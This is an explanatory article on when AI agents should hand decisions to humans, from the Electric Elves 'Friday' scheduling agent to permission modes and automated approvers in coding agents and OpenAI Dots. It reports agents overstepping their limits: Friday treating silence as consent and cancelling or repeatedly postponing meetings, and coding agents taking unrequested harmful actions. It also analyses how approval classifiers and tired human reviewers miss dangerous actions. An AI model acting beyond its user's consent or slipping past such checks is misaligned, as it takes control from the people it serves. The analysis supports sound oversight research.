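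The cancelled research meeting and the unwanted talk show two flaws in the time limit. Friday had classed each decision as one for its user, but made it anyway when the user had not replied after five minutes. It treated silence as consent, as a level 6 system does, and it waited the same five minutes no matter how much harm a wrong decision could do.

Five minutes was also far too short for some users. On average, people took five minutes to reply at a workstation, an hour on a handheld computer, and about two days when deciding whether to give a talk. If replies arrive at a steady rate, as the researchers later assumed, about 63% of people at a workstation would answer within the limit, compared with 8% of those using a handheld.

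The repeated postponements had a different cause. Each one correctly followed a rule that Friday had learned, but the rule didn't account for how annoying they were together. Scerri and colleagues think decision trees might eventually have learned to handle all these cases, but only with a very large number of examples.

### Asking as one step in a plan

Other researchers had already built software that weighed the benefit of asking against the benefit of acting. Eric Horvitz's LookOut, for example, helped people manage their calendars. It could act, do nothing or open a dialogue with the user, who was normally sitting at the computer. Its calculations did not account for the chance that the user would not answer in time.

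A one-time choice between asking and acting can work if the user answers promptly or nobody else is waiting. In the research group, people were often away from their desks while colleagues waited for them. Friday wasted the colleagues' time if it asked and kept waiting, but if it acted at once, it decided without information that only the user had.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence that sets out who may make a decision, for how long, and what happens if they don't make it. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human and A gives it to the agent. Under the five-minute rule, written H(5)A, the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides itself if the human hasn't.

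A third kind of step, D, changes the arrangements with other people to allow more time for a decision, usually by postponing the meeting. Under HDHA, Friday asks its user, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, waits again, and decides for itself only if the user still has not replied. A strategy can also include passing the decision to another person.

Friday has to plan the whole sequence because the value of each step depends on what comes after it. Asking a well-informed user who often fails to reply is less risky if Friday can take the decision back later. One 15-minute postponement may annoy colleagues less than three five-minute ones.

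### How long to wait for an answer

Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected value of each strategy. If an agent asks a human and then decides for itself at time T, the expected value is:

expected value = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

The first part covers the cases in which the human replies before T, and the second covers the cases in which the agent has to decide. The symbols have these meanings:

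- t is the time since the agent asked, and T is the time at which it stops waiting.
- P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t. Its integral from 0 to T is the chance that the human replies by then.
- Q_H(t) is the expected quality of the human's decision at time t. Even a small chance of a disastrous mistake can lower it a lot.
- Q_A(t) is the expected quality of the agent's decision at time t.
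- W(t) is the cost of having no decision until time t, such as the time that colleagues spend waiting in a meeting room.

Suppose that the user's decision is worth 10 points and the agent's is worth 6. Replies arrive at a steady rate of 0.2 a minute, which makes the average reply time five minutes, and a delay of t minutes costs 0.05t² points. A reply improves the decision by 4 points, so waiting brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points a minute. The cost of delay is meanwhile growing by 0.1t points a minute. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

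0.2 × (10 − 6) > 0.1 × t

The two sides are equal at 8 minutes, so the agent should stop waiting and decide then. The user will have replied by that time about 80% of the time. This strategy averages 8.0 points, compared with 6 for acting at once and 7.5 for waiting however long the reply takes.

The agent has a deadline in this example only because each minute of delay loses more points than the last. If every minute of delay lost 0.5 points, the expected gain of 0.8 would always be larger, and the agent should never take the decision back. If every minute lost 1 point, it should not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues reach a similar general conclusion that if replies come at a steady rate and losses from delay do not accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting.

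### Buying time

The agent in the example may have a better option at its deadline than deciding for itself. Suppose it can postpone the meeting by 15 minutes at a cost of 2 points, and that delay costs nothing more until the new starting time. The user has about a 95% chance of replying in those 15 minutes. If no reply comes, the agent is back where it began, with a strategy worth 8.0 points. Postponing is therefore worth

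0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 − 2 = 7.9 points

This is more than the 6 points the agent would get by deciding. Because the agent now has a better fallback, it should wait only about four minutes for an answer and then postpone the meeting. The average result rises from 8.0 to about 8.6, and the user makes the decision more than 99% of the time instead of 80%.

Extra time helps only if the user can reply, so a 15-minute delay is no use when the user is on a long flight. Scerri and colleagues found that delaying is most valuable when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high, since people who answer quickly seldom need the extra time. Later postponements may also do more harm than the first, because colleagues become more annoyed each time. The agent that moved a meeting almost 50 times did not account for this growing annoyance.

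### From the formula to a working agent

In practice, the chance of a reply changes as people move around, so the researchers implemented the strategies as a Markov decision process, a model for planning a series of actions when their results are uncertain. It consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step.

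Each of Friday's states included the time relative to the meeting, the user's location and any reply the user had given. Each meeting had 2,800 possible states, mainly because the researchers divided time finely. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or would not attend.

In practice, the formula's quantities were rewards and penalties. Friday lost points for postponing a meeting, keeping people waiting and contacting its user. It lost more points for a phone message than for a box on the user's screen. It gained points if the meeting took place and more if the user attended. The researchers gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty, which ruled it out.

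A procedure called value iteration then found the best action in every state. It starts with each state's immediate reward and repeatedly adds the expected value of the states that could follow. The resulting list of actions, called a policy, lets Friday switch actions as soon as its user moves or replies.

*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) gives an example of a policy. If the user has not arrived five minutes before a meeting, the agent Friday asks what to do. At the starting time, it keeps waiting for an answer. If the user is still missing five minutes after that, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority.

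Scerri and colleagues also used the formula to compare simpler strategies. The table gives the expected values for two kinds of meeting, with the user either in their office or away from the department.

| Situation | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
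| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses are unrealistic for a late meeting. They come from an assumption that the harm from delay grows exponentially, which the researchers chose partly because it simplified the mathematics. The comparison between acting at once and asking first is more informative. Asking first was much better for a small meeting, even when the user was away, but it gained nothing for a large meeting if the user was away, because a reply was unlikely to come before the delay did too much harm.

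The working agents did not follow these simple strategies exactly. In four of the six situations the researchers compared, Friday's policy was to postpone the meeting twice before asking its user anything. The researchers set these postponements aside when they reported that the policies matched the formula, but it matters to the people attending that an agent could move their meeting without first consulting its user.

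### Seven months in the office

Ten people used the agents heavily between June and December 2000. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and an agent acting alone usually made at least half of those delays. Chalupsky and colleagues report that 1,128 meetings were monitored over the same seven months and 285 were rescheduled, 230 automatically and 55 by hand. The two papers may have counted meetings differently. In both, the agents did a large share of the rescheduling, but people still stepped in regularly.

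After the researchers introduced the new design, the agents never repeated any of the four mistakes. The remaining errors were usually small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members relied on the agents so much for lunch that a local restaurant owner joked about marketing to computers, and they rarely emailed each other about delays.

Seven months of real meetings is a more demanding test than an hour in a simulator. But the users included the people who built the system, and there was no comparison group. The builders also already knew which mistakes to prevent. The new design heavily penalised wrong cancellations and ruled out a fourth postponement, and those two changes might have prevented some of the mistakes even without planned sequences of handoffs.

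The agents also ran auctions to choose speakers for the group's research meetings. Each user's Friday agent submitted a bid stating whether the user was able and willing to speak. The agent running the auction could pick a winner itself or leave the choice to the team leader. It picked the speaker in six of eight auctions, and people intervened in the other two, one of which went to a visitor.

Because the auctions differed little from week to week, the researchers found they could replace the planning software with three lines of code that followed one ask-then-act strategy. In one auction, the planning software stopped with 25% of the available time left, and the simpler code would have stopped with 26%. A fixed rule for handoffs may be good enough when reply times and the harm from delay hardly change. It is also much easier for a user to understand than a policy covering 2,800 states.

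The agents caused problems that their expected-value calculations left out. Friday posted its user's location on a web page, which helped colleagues find each other but made users feel they had less privacy. Some people started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. A later account by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), subtitled "What Went Wrong and Why", draws lessons about privacy and social norms as well as when agents should act alone. The AI Incident Database lists the project as *Incident 44*, for violating users' privacy and failing to respect the office's social norms.

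### When the agent overrates itself

The formula finds the best time to stop waiting only if the designer has correct models of how well each party decides and how likely each is to reply, a condition Scerri and colleagues acknowledge. They also assumed that a user who replied would give the correct answer.

Friday estimated the quality of its own decisions from a model of its user's behaviour. If it was considering a 15-minute postponement, for example, it estimated the chance that the user would arrive by the new start time. If that model was wrong, Friday would also misjudge how good its decision was, and the calculation had no separate check for this.

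In the worked example, the agent's decision is really worth 6 points. The table shows what happens if the agent overestimates this value, when everything else stays the same and the agent cannot postpone the meeting.

| Agent's rating of its own decision | Time before it acts | Chance that the user replies first | Average result the agent predicts | Actual average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (correct) | 8 minutes | 80% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
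| 8 | 4 minutes | 55% | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| 9 | 2 minutes | 33% | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 minutes | 0% | 10.0 | 6.0 |

Each point of overrating shortens the deadline by two minutes. An agent that rates itself 8 waits 4 minutes, because 0.2 × (10 − 8) = 0.1 × t gives t = 4, and one that rates itself 9 waits only 2. As overrating increases, the agent predicts better results while its actual results get worse, so its own forecasts would not reveal the problem.

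The user's chance of making the decision falls much faster than the average result. When the agent rates itself 9, the average result drops by about a tenth, from 8.0 to 7.2, but the user's chance of deciding drops from 80% to 33%. Someone who looked only at average results might not notice that the agent had taken over most of the decisions.

An agent that overrates its own decisions also sees no reason to postpone. If it correctly rates them at 6 points, it should prefer a postponement worth 7.9. If it rates them at 8, it would decide at once when its time ran out, because it would value postponing at only 7.9.

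In this example, an agent loses fewer points by underrating its own decision than by overrating it. If it rates its decision at 2 instead of 6, it waits up to 16 minutes for a reply and averages about 7.8 points. If it overrates its decision by 4 points, it never asks and averages 6. Most users reply well before 16 minutes, so the extra waiting seldom happens. But if the other people would leave after ten minutes, waiting 16 could be the worse mistake.

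The deadline also falls from 8 minutes to 4 if the agent's estimate of the harm from delay is twice the true value, or if its estimate of how often users reply is half the true value. A user who sees only that the agent stopped waiting after 4 minutes cannot tell which estimate was wrong. Scerri and colleagues note that someone with many decisions to make is less likely to answer any one of them promptly, so asking too often could lower the reply rate.

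The researchers tested how sensitive Friday's policy was to the weights in its reward function. Small changes around the settings they used made little difference to how often Friday would ask. Friday asked most when the penalty for postponing a meeting or keeping people waiting was moderate. It asked less when the penalty was low, because its mistakes then mattered little, and less when the penalty was high, because it could not risk a slow reply.

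At other settings, the policy could change abruptly. The least stable results came from varying the value of holding the meeting without the user, because this also changed the expected quality of Friday's decisions. These tests show how the policy responds to its settings, but not whether Friday's estimates of its decision quality were accurate.

One way to check an agent's self-rating would be to have it record what it would have done each time it asks the user, and compare that with the answer. The comparison would miss questions that users never answered, which might be the harder ones. It would still be better than relying on the agent's own rating, especially since current AI models tend to overrate their own work.

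### When the agent and the user want different things

The formula also applies the same standard, chosen by the designer, to the user's decision and the agent's. Friday's standard was mainly the interests of the team. Its reward function for meetings gave points when a meeting took place and when the user contributed to it, but had no term for other things the user might want to do with that hour.

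Suppose a user wants to skip a meeting to finish a paper. That decision is worth 10 points to the user but only 7 to the team. The agent would tell everyone that the user is coming, which is also worth 7 to the team. The agent therefore calculates no gain from asking, since 0.2 × (7 − 7) = 0, and its deadline is zero minutes.

Disagreement therefore shortens the wait just as overrating does, and it does so when the user has most reason to want a say. More accurate self-assessment would not solve this problem. The agent in this example doesn't ask because it rates its decision highly, and by the team's standard that rating is perfectly accurate.

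One argument for giving Friday the team's goals is that a meeting affects everyone who attends. An agent that served only its own user might keep ten people waiting to save that user a minor inconvenience. But users need to know whose interests their agent puts first. Someone who thinks Friday works for them may take its silence to mean that nothing important has come up.

### Limits that the agent cannot trade away

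Some users wanted certain decisions always to come to them. The researchers added a tool that let users forbid or require particular actions or situations. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Others stopped their agents from acting alone in certain circumstances. For example, a user could require Friday to ask whenever a meeting was due to start and the user was in the office.

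These rules are the reverse of a standing permission, because the user refuses a whole class of actions in advance. Friday's software applied the prohibitions before it compared expected values, so no estimated benefit could override them. It also ruled out earlier steps that might lead to a forbidden situation. Such a prohibition therefore holds even if the agent overrates itself or has different goals, as long as the agent recognises the situations it covers.

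Users still have to foresee the situations that matter. The researchers combined all the users' rules and got only ten. These removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the version they tested, but left Friday many choices. A rule that forbids Friday to act alone can also leave colleagues waiting for someone who does not reply, which was the original problem. A user could avoid some of this by forbidding Friday to cancel a meeting but letting it postpone one.

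Another option, which Scerri and colleagues left to future work, was to let the agent make a decision that the user could later reverse. This would work better for decisions that are easy to undo, such as a short postponement, than for cancelling a meeting with the director. The user would stay in charge only if they found out about the decision while they could still change it.

The user also needs to know that there is a deadline for answering. An agent that asks by email may not know whether the user has read the message, and the user may not know that they have a decision to make. The agent could write "I will postpone the 3:00 meeting to 3:15 if you have not answered by 3:05", so that the user knows what it is about to do and how long they have to stop it.

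## Coding agents and permission prompts

A coding agent is an AI program that does software work by reading and changing files and running commands. Friday asked its user about a meeting or a talk, but a coding agent can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session. Most of these requests are for routine steps, such as running a test, but a few are for steps that could delete a database or publish a password if the agent has misunderstood its task. Permission settings determine which steps the agent must ask about and who answers.

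### From approving each command to approving none

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let users choose how much the agent may do without asking. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The table draws on *permission modes* in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, as of late November 2026, and on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, from June.

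| Setting | What the agent may do | Kind of handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Asks before most edits, commands and network access | Negotiated, for each action |
| Claude Code, plan | Investigates and proposes a plan, then edits once the user approves it | Negotiated, for many actions at once |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Edits files in the project folder freely and asks about most other actions | Human-initiated for edits, negotiated for the rest |
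| Claude Code, auto | Acts if a second AI model approves | System-initiated |
| Claude Code, don't ask | Does only routine reading and what the user has allowed in advance | Human-initiated, in advance |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Does almost anything without a check | Human-initiated, once |
| Codex, on request | Works freely in the sandbox and asks the user before leaving it | Negotiated, at the sandbox's edge |
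| Codex, Auto-review | Works freely in the sandbox, and a second agent answers requests to leave it | System-initiated |
| Codex, never ask | Works within the sandbox without prompts | Human-initiated, in advance |
| Codex, full access | Works with no sandbox and no prompts | Human-initiated, once |

The "accept edits" setting is a standing permission because one choice covers every later edit in the folder. Auto mode and Auto-review count as system-initiated because software decides whether to allow each action and whether to tell the user about it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is true for the agent, whose limits stay the same, but the user no longer makes the decision.

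When users approve a plan in Claude Code, they also choose the mode that follows, either auto mode or one in which they review each edit. A user can therefore accept a plan and give up the right to check its steps with one keystroke, which is risky if people miss faults in plans, as the airline pilots did.

Users can change modes, but many will keep the one they start with. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. By late November, it was the starting mode for terminal sessions on nearly all accounts. Claude Code shows a notice the first time and displays the current mode in a status bar. Someone who overlooks both might believe that the agent will ask before acting, when a second model, a classifier, is already approving or blocking actions in their place.

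Codex sends requests to the user unless they choose Auto-review. It once had a stricter policy, "untrusted", under which it asked before running any command that changed anything, even inside the sandbox. OpenAI retired this policy on 20 August, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026). Users who want to approve every change can still start Codex in a read-only sandbox.

Both products return some decisions to the user. A coding agent can usually just stop when this happens, unlike a car on a motorway. Auto mode pauses and starts showing prompts again after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Auto-review stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

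Claude Code handles a user's silence more cautiously than Friday did. Even in auto mode, if the agent tries to delete something as important as the user's home folder, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers in that time, Claude Code refuses the command.

Users can also forbid actions in advance, as Friday's users did. A "deny" rule in Claude Code applies in every mode. The classifier also applies limits a user types into the conversation, such as not publishing any code yet, but Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

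Under Auto-review, the user does not always make the final decision. They can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. Billings would probably have objected to this, although the user can choose a different reviewer setting.

### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how people supervise coding agents. The company analysed millions of interactions, using its own AI model to classify them. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions gave it full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions.

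More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting, as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

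Some of the increase in interruptions may occur because users under automatic approval can stop a bad step only by interrupting, while users in Manual mode can refuse it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people watched no more closely. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

The comparison is also between different people. It included only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

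Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The agent also stopped itself to ask for clarification. In 500,000 sessions, it did this more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than interruptions as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

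These figures cover late 2025 and early 2026, when Manual mode was the default. Auto mode now encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so it may stop itself less often than it did then.

### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to interpret

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. The two figures may cover different groups of users, so the increase does not prove that people became less careful.

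A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is careless. If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%, but so will someone who refuses 3% at random. To tell them apart, you have to know which requests each one refused.

People using Claude Code reject plans much more often than commands, turning down 39% of them. A plan is easier to judge because it describes what the agent intends to do, while a command may mean little to someone who does not know what it will change. But people may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they think it is unsafe.

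Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Without automatic review, then, an agent's actions would often go unreviewed.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

For the August report, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

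They refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which one can work out all four combinations:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. They caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which are the ones a second check needs to catch.

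The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because the code was not theirs and they would not have to repair any damage. But real developers may go weeks without seeing a dangerous request, which could make them even less alert. Anthropic does not report how often the testers and the classifier refused harmless commands in this study, so the study compares only how often they approved dangerous ones. The company also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

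Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, and the systems may have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons, so the difference in approver may not explain the gap.

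Human reviewers did better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules in advance.

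The rules could allow each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, forbid it, or require the agent to ask first. Based on the published counts, people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of overreach. This was 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model, which implies that those two blocked roughly 60% and 54%.

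Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, so the rules settled little in advance. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11, yet people approved more of the overreaching actions. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went through, 133 of them with a person's approval. Perhaps participants approved more because they thought their rules had already dealt with the worst cases.

People may have done so much better here than in Anthropic's study because bad requests were common. When seven of 18 requests go too far, a reviewer soon learns to look for the next one. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to what a developer normally sees. The experiments also had different participants and tasks, so the frequency of bad requests may explain only part of the gap.

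### How often automated approvers are wrong

An automated approver can approve something harmful or refuse something harmless. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, as in Anthropic's March figures. The fast first stage of Anthropic's classifier errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Alone, the first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones taken from real sessions. With both stages, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary actions but let through 17% of the dangerous ones.

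That means about 40 needless blocks instead of 850 for every 10,000 harmless actions. In exchange, Anthropic accepted that more dangerous actions would be missed, probably because people would turn off a tool that kept stopping for no reason.

OpenAI has published similar figures from use inside the company. In an illustration from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer refused seven, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of these, so the user had to deal with only three requests instead of 720.

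AmPermBench, a set of 128 scenarios built by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich, is a harder test. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises their results for an earlier version of auto mode.

| Test | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: 10,000 actions by employees' agents | not applicable | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March: 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | not applicable |
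| Anthropic, March: 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% | not applicable |
| Anthropic, August: 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% | not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues: requests that users had approved | not applicable | 0.9% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: invented actions that went too far | 9.7% | not reported |
| AmPermBench: 253 actions | 81% | 19.8% |

The 17% figure is nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. AmPermBench's 81% is so high partly because its instructions are deliberately ambiguous. Its figures are a poor estimate of errors in ordinary use, but they show that an approver's error rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what they want.

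Anthropic similarly found that in most of the classifier's mistakes, it had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up some work, for example, does not necessarily cover permanently deleting part of it.

OpenAI's 0.9% figure has a different weakness. The researchers measured refusals against requests that users had approved, and treated those approvals as correct. If users approve almost everything without looking, some of the reviewer's "false" refusals may have been right.

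Other automated approvers do much worse. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested several on dangerous coding tasks, each paired with a harmless twin. One, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, blocked the harmful command in 14.7% of the dangerous tasks and falsely blocked 15.7% of the twins, so its refusals did not indicate which command was dangerous. Another blocked at least one command in 87% of tasks but stopped the harmful one in only 8.8%, so a user could have seen its frequent refusals and thought it was working well.

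Neither company presents its approver as a guarantee. Anthropic calls auto mode a clear improvement on having no checks but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August study.

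### Have people stopped checking, or do they check results instead?

Developers approve more steps without looking at them closely. They may have given up checking, or they may have switched from checking each step to watching what the agent produces. Anthropic favours the second explanation. It argues that oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

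*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives this some support. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. They were still checking the agent's work, but they did it by reviewing the finished code.

That protects them only from harm that appears in the code. If the agent reads a file of passwords or deletes a folder outside the project, the finished program may show no sign of it. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers did.

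Other evidence suggests that people do give up. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is hard to explain as a change of strategy, because the testers failed to stop a danger shown on their screens.

The prompts themselves may be partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. Even a clear prompt may leave out something important, because a harmless-looking step can complete a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026)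 points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

Approval and interruption rates cannot show whether people have stopped checking or changed what they check. Other data could:

- **Planted requests.** A company could show consenting users an occasional fake dangerous prompt in their own projects, with nothing behind it. People who had given up on prompts would miss it. To find out whether they were watching results, the company would also have to plant a harmless but visible mistake in the agent's work.
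- **Refusals by risk.** Someone who is still reading prompts should take longer over risky ones and refuse them more often. Someone clicking by habit would treat them all alike.
- **Time to discovery.** If people are watching results, they should find harmful actions soon after they happen, while they can still undo them. If they have stopped checking, the damage will come to light late or through somebody else.
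- **The same people over time.** Following each user from their first session would show whether they change their habits, or whether careful people simply use the agent less.

Watching results works best with help from software. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes keeping logs of what the agent did and why. When security software reports something unusual, an AI system examines the log and passes its analysis to the security team. This can reveal a pattern that no single permission prompt would show, but only after the agent has acted.

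Letting an agent act without approval is also much safer when its actions are reversible. *Shall We Approve?* tested a system that had no approver but let the agent undo its own changes. The agent undid something at least once in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and only three of those 66 ended in harm. Of the other 36 runs, 33 ended in harm. An undo function helps only if a person or the agent notices the mistake, and it cannot take back a sent email or a leaked password. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the agent actions in its February sample as irreversible, so asking a person to approve those need not mean many prompts.

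### A hundred quick prompts or five slow ones

Suppose a developer gets 100 permission prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each, or nearly 17 minutes in total. If a filter picks out the five riskiest and lets the other 95 run, the developer can spend two minutes on each risky request and finish in ten minutes. This takes 40% less time and gives each risky request 12 times as much attention.

How many harmful requests the developer misses depends on the filter. Suppose one request a day is harmful, which makes 100 over 100 working days, and the developer recognises a harmful request 80% of the time when given two minutes. A developer who spends ten seconds on every prompt, and does as well as Anthropic's testers, will catch about 14 of the 100. The table shows the results with the filter.

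| Chance that the filter picks the harmful request | Caught | Missed by the filter | Missed by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 90% | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 19% | 15 | 81 | 4 |

Even a filter that misses half the harmful requests would nearly triple the number caught. The last row uses the share of harmful actions that auto mode stopped in AmPermBench, and at that rate the developer would do about as well by glancing at every request.

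The answer changes if the developer was already checking properly. Someone who caught 60% of harmful requests at ten seconds each, roughly as Yan's participants did, would need a filter that picked out at least 75% of them to match that rate. The 80% catch rate is also a guess. If two minutes of attention raised the rate only to 20%, a developer with a perfect filter would catch 20 harmful requests instead of 14. Yan's rule-writers saw fewer prompts but judged them less accurately, so developers would probably need a clearer account of what each action would do as well as more time.

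A fixed limit of five also means that on a day when the agent attempts eight dangerous actions, at least three will run without anyone seeing them, however good the filter is. Showing every request above a certain level of risk would be safer, even if review took longer on some days.

The developer could use the time saved to check the filter, for example by reviewing three randomly chosen requests from the other 95 for two minutes each. This would do little for one developer, because a filter that is right 90% of the time would let ten harmful requests past in 100 days, and there is only about a one-in-four chance that any of them would be in the sample. But if 1,000 developers did the same and pooled their results, they would come across about 300 harmful requests and recognise around 250, enough for the company to estimate how often its filter was wrong and on what kinds of request.

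## When an AI agent proposes to take on more

Most permission prompts in a coding session concern a single action, but an agent can also ask for standing permission to act without further prompts. Suppose an email agent drafts replies for a consultant, who reads each one and presses send. After a few weeks, the agent tells her that she has sent its last 200 replies without changing a word, and asks to start sending replies without her review.

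If she agrees, she gives the agent a standing permission and stops seeing the replies, which are the main thing she would need to review to reconsider. In the Army's experiment, software also proposed handoffs and left the decision to the pilot, but it followed a fixed workload formula, and each arrangement lasted at most ten minutes. The email agent chooses when to ask, how to word the request and what evidence to include, and the permission has no end date.

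### What Dots do alone and what they ask about

Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in September 2026, already make more limited proposals. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as agents that "take on ongoing responsibility". According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot keeps working between conversations, and users choose what it may do on its own and can pause it at any time.

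When a dot, OpenAI's always-on agent, has no assigned task, it looks through the user's connected apps for ways to help. It can only read during this research (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) gives an example from an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. The tester kept authority over sending the invoice, but the dot had started the exchange.

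Purchases also need the user's approval. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this over time.

A login can last much longer than the task that prompted it. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves a dot's use of a saved password once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Someone who approves a login to check one delivery may not realise that the dot can still use the account a week later.

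The person who sets the rules may also not be the person they affect. *Workspace agents security overview* says that a separate kind of agent, which OpenAI sells to organisations, needs human approval by default for actions that change something, but that an agent's author can alter this. A colleague who uses the agent may then have no say in whether it asks for approval.

More people will soon face such choices. OpenAI first offered Dots only to Pro subscribers, but extended them to ChatGPT Plus in December 2026 at no extra cost (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

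### Does the agent see a real opportunity?

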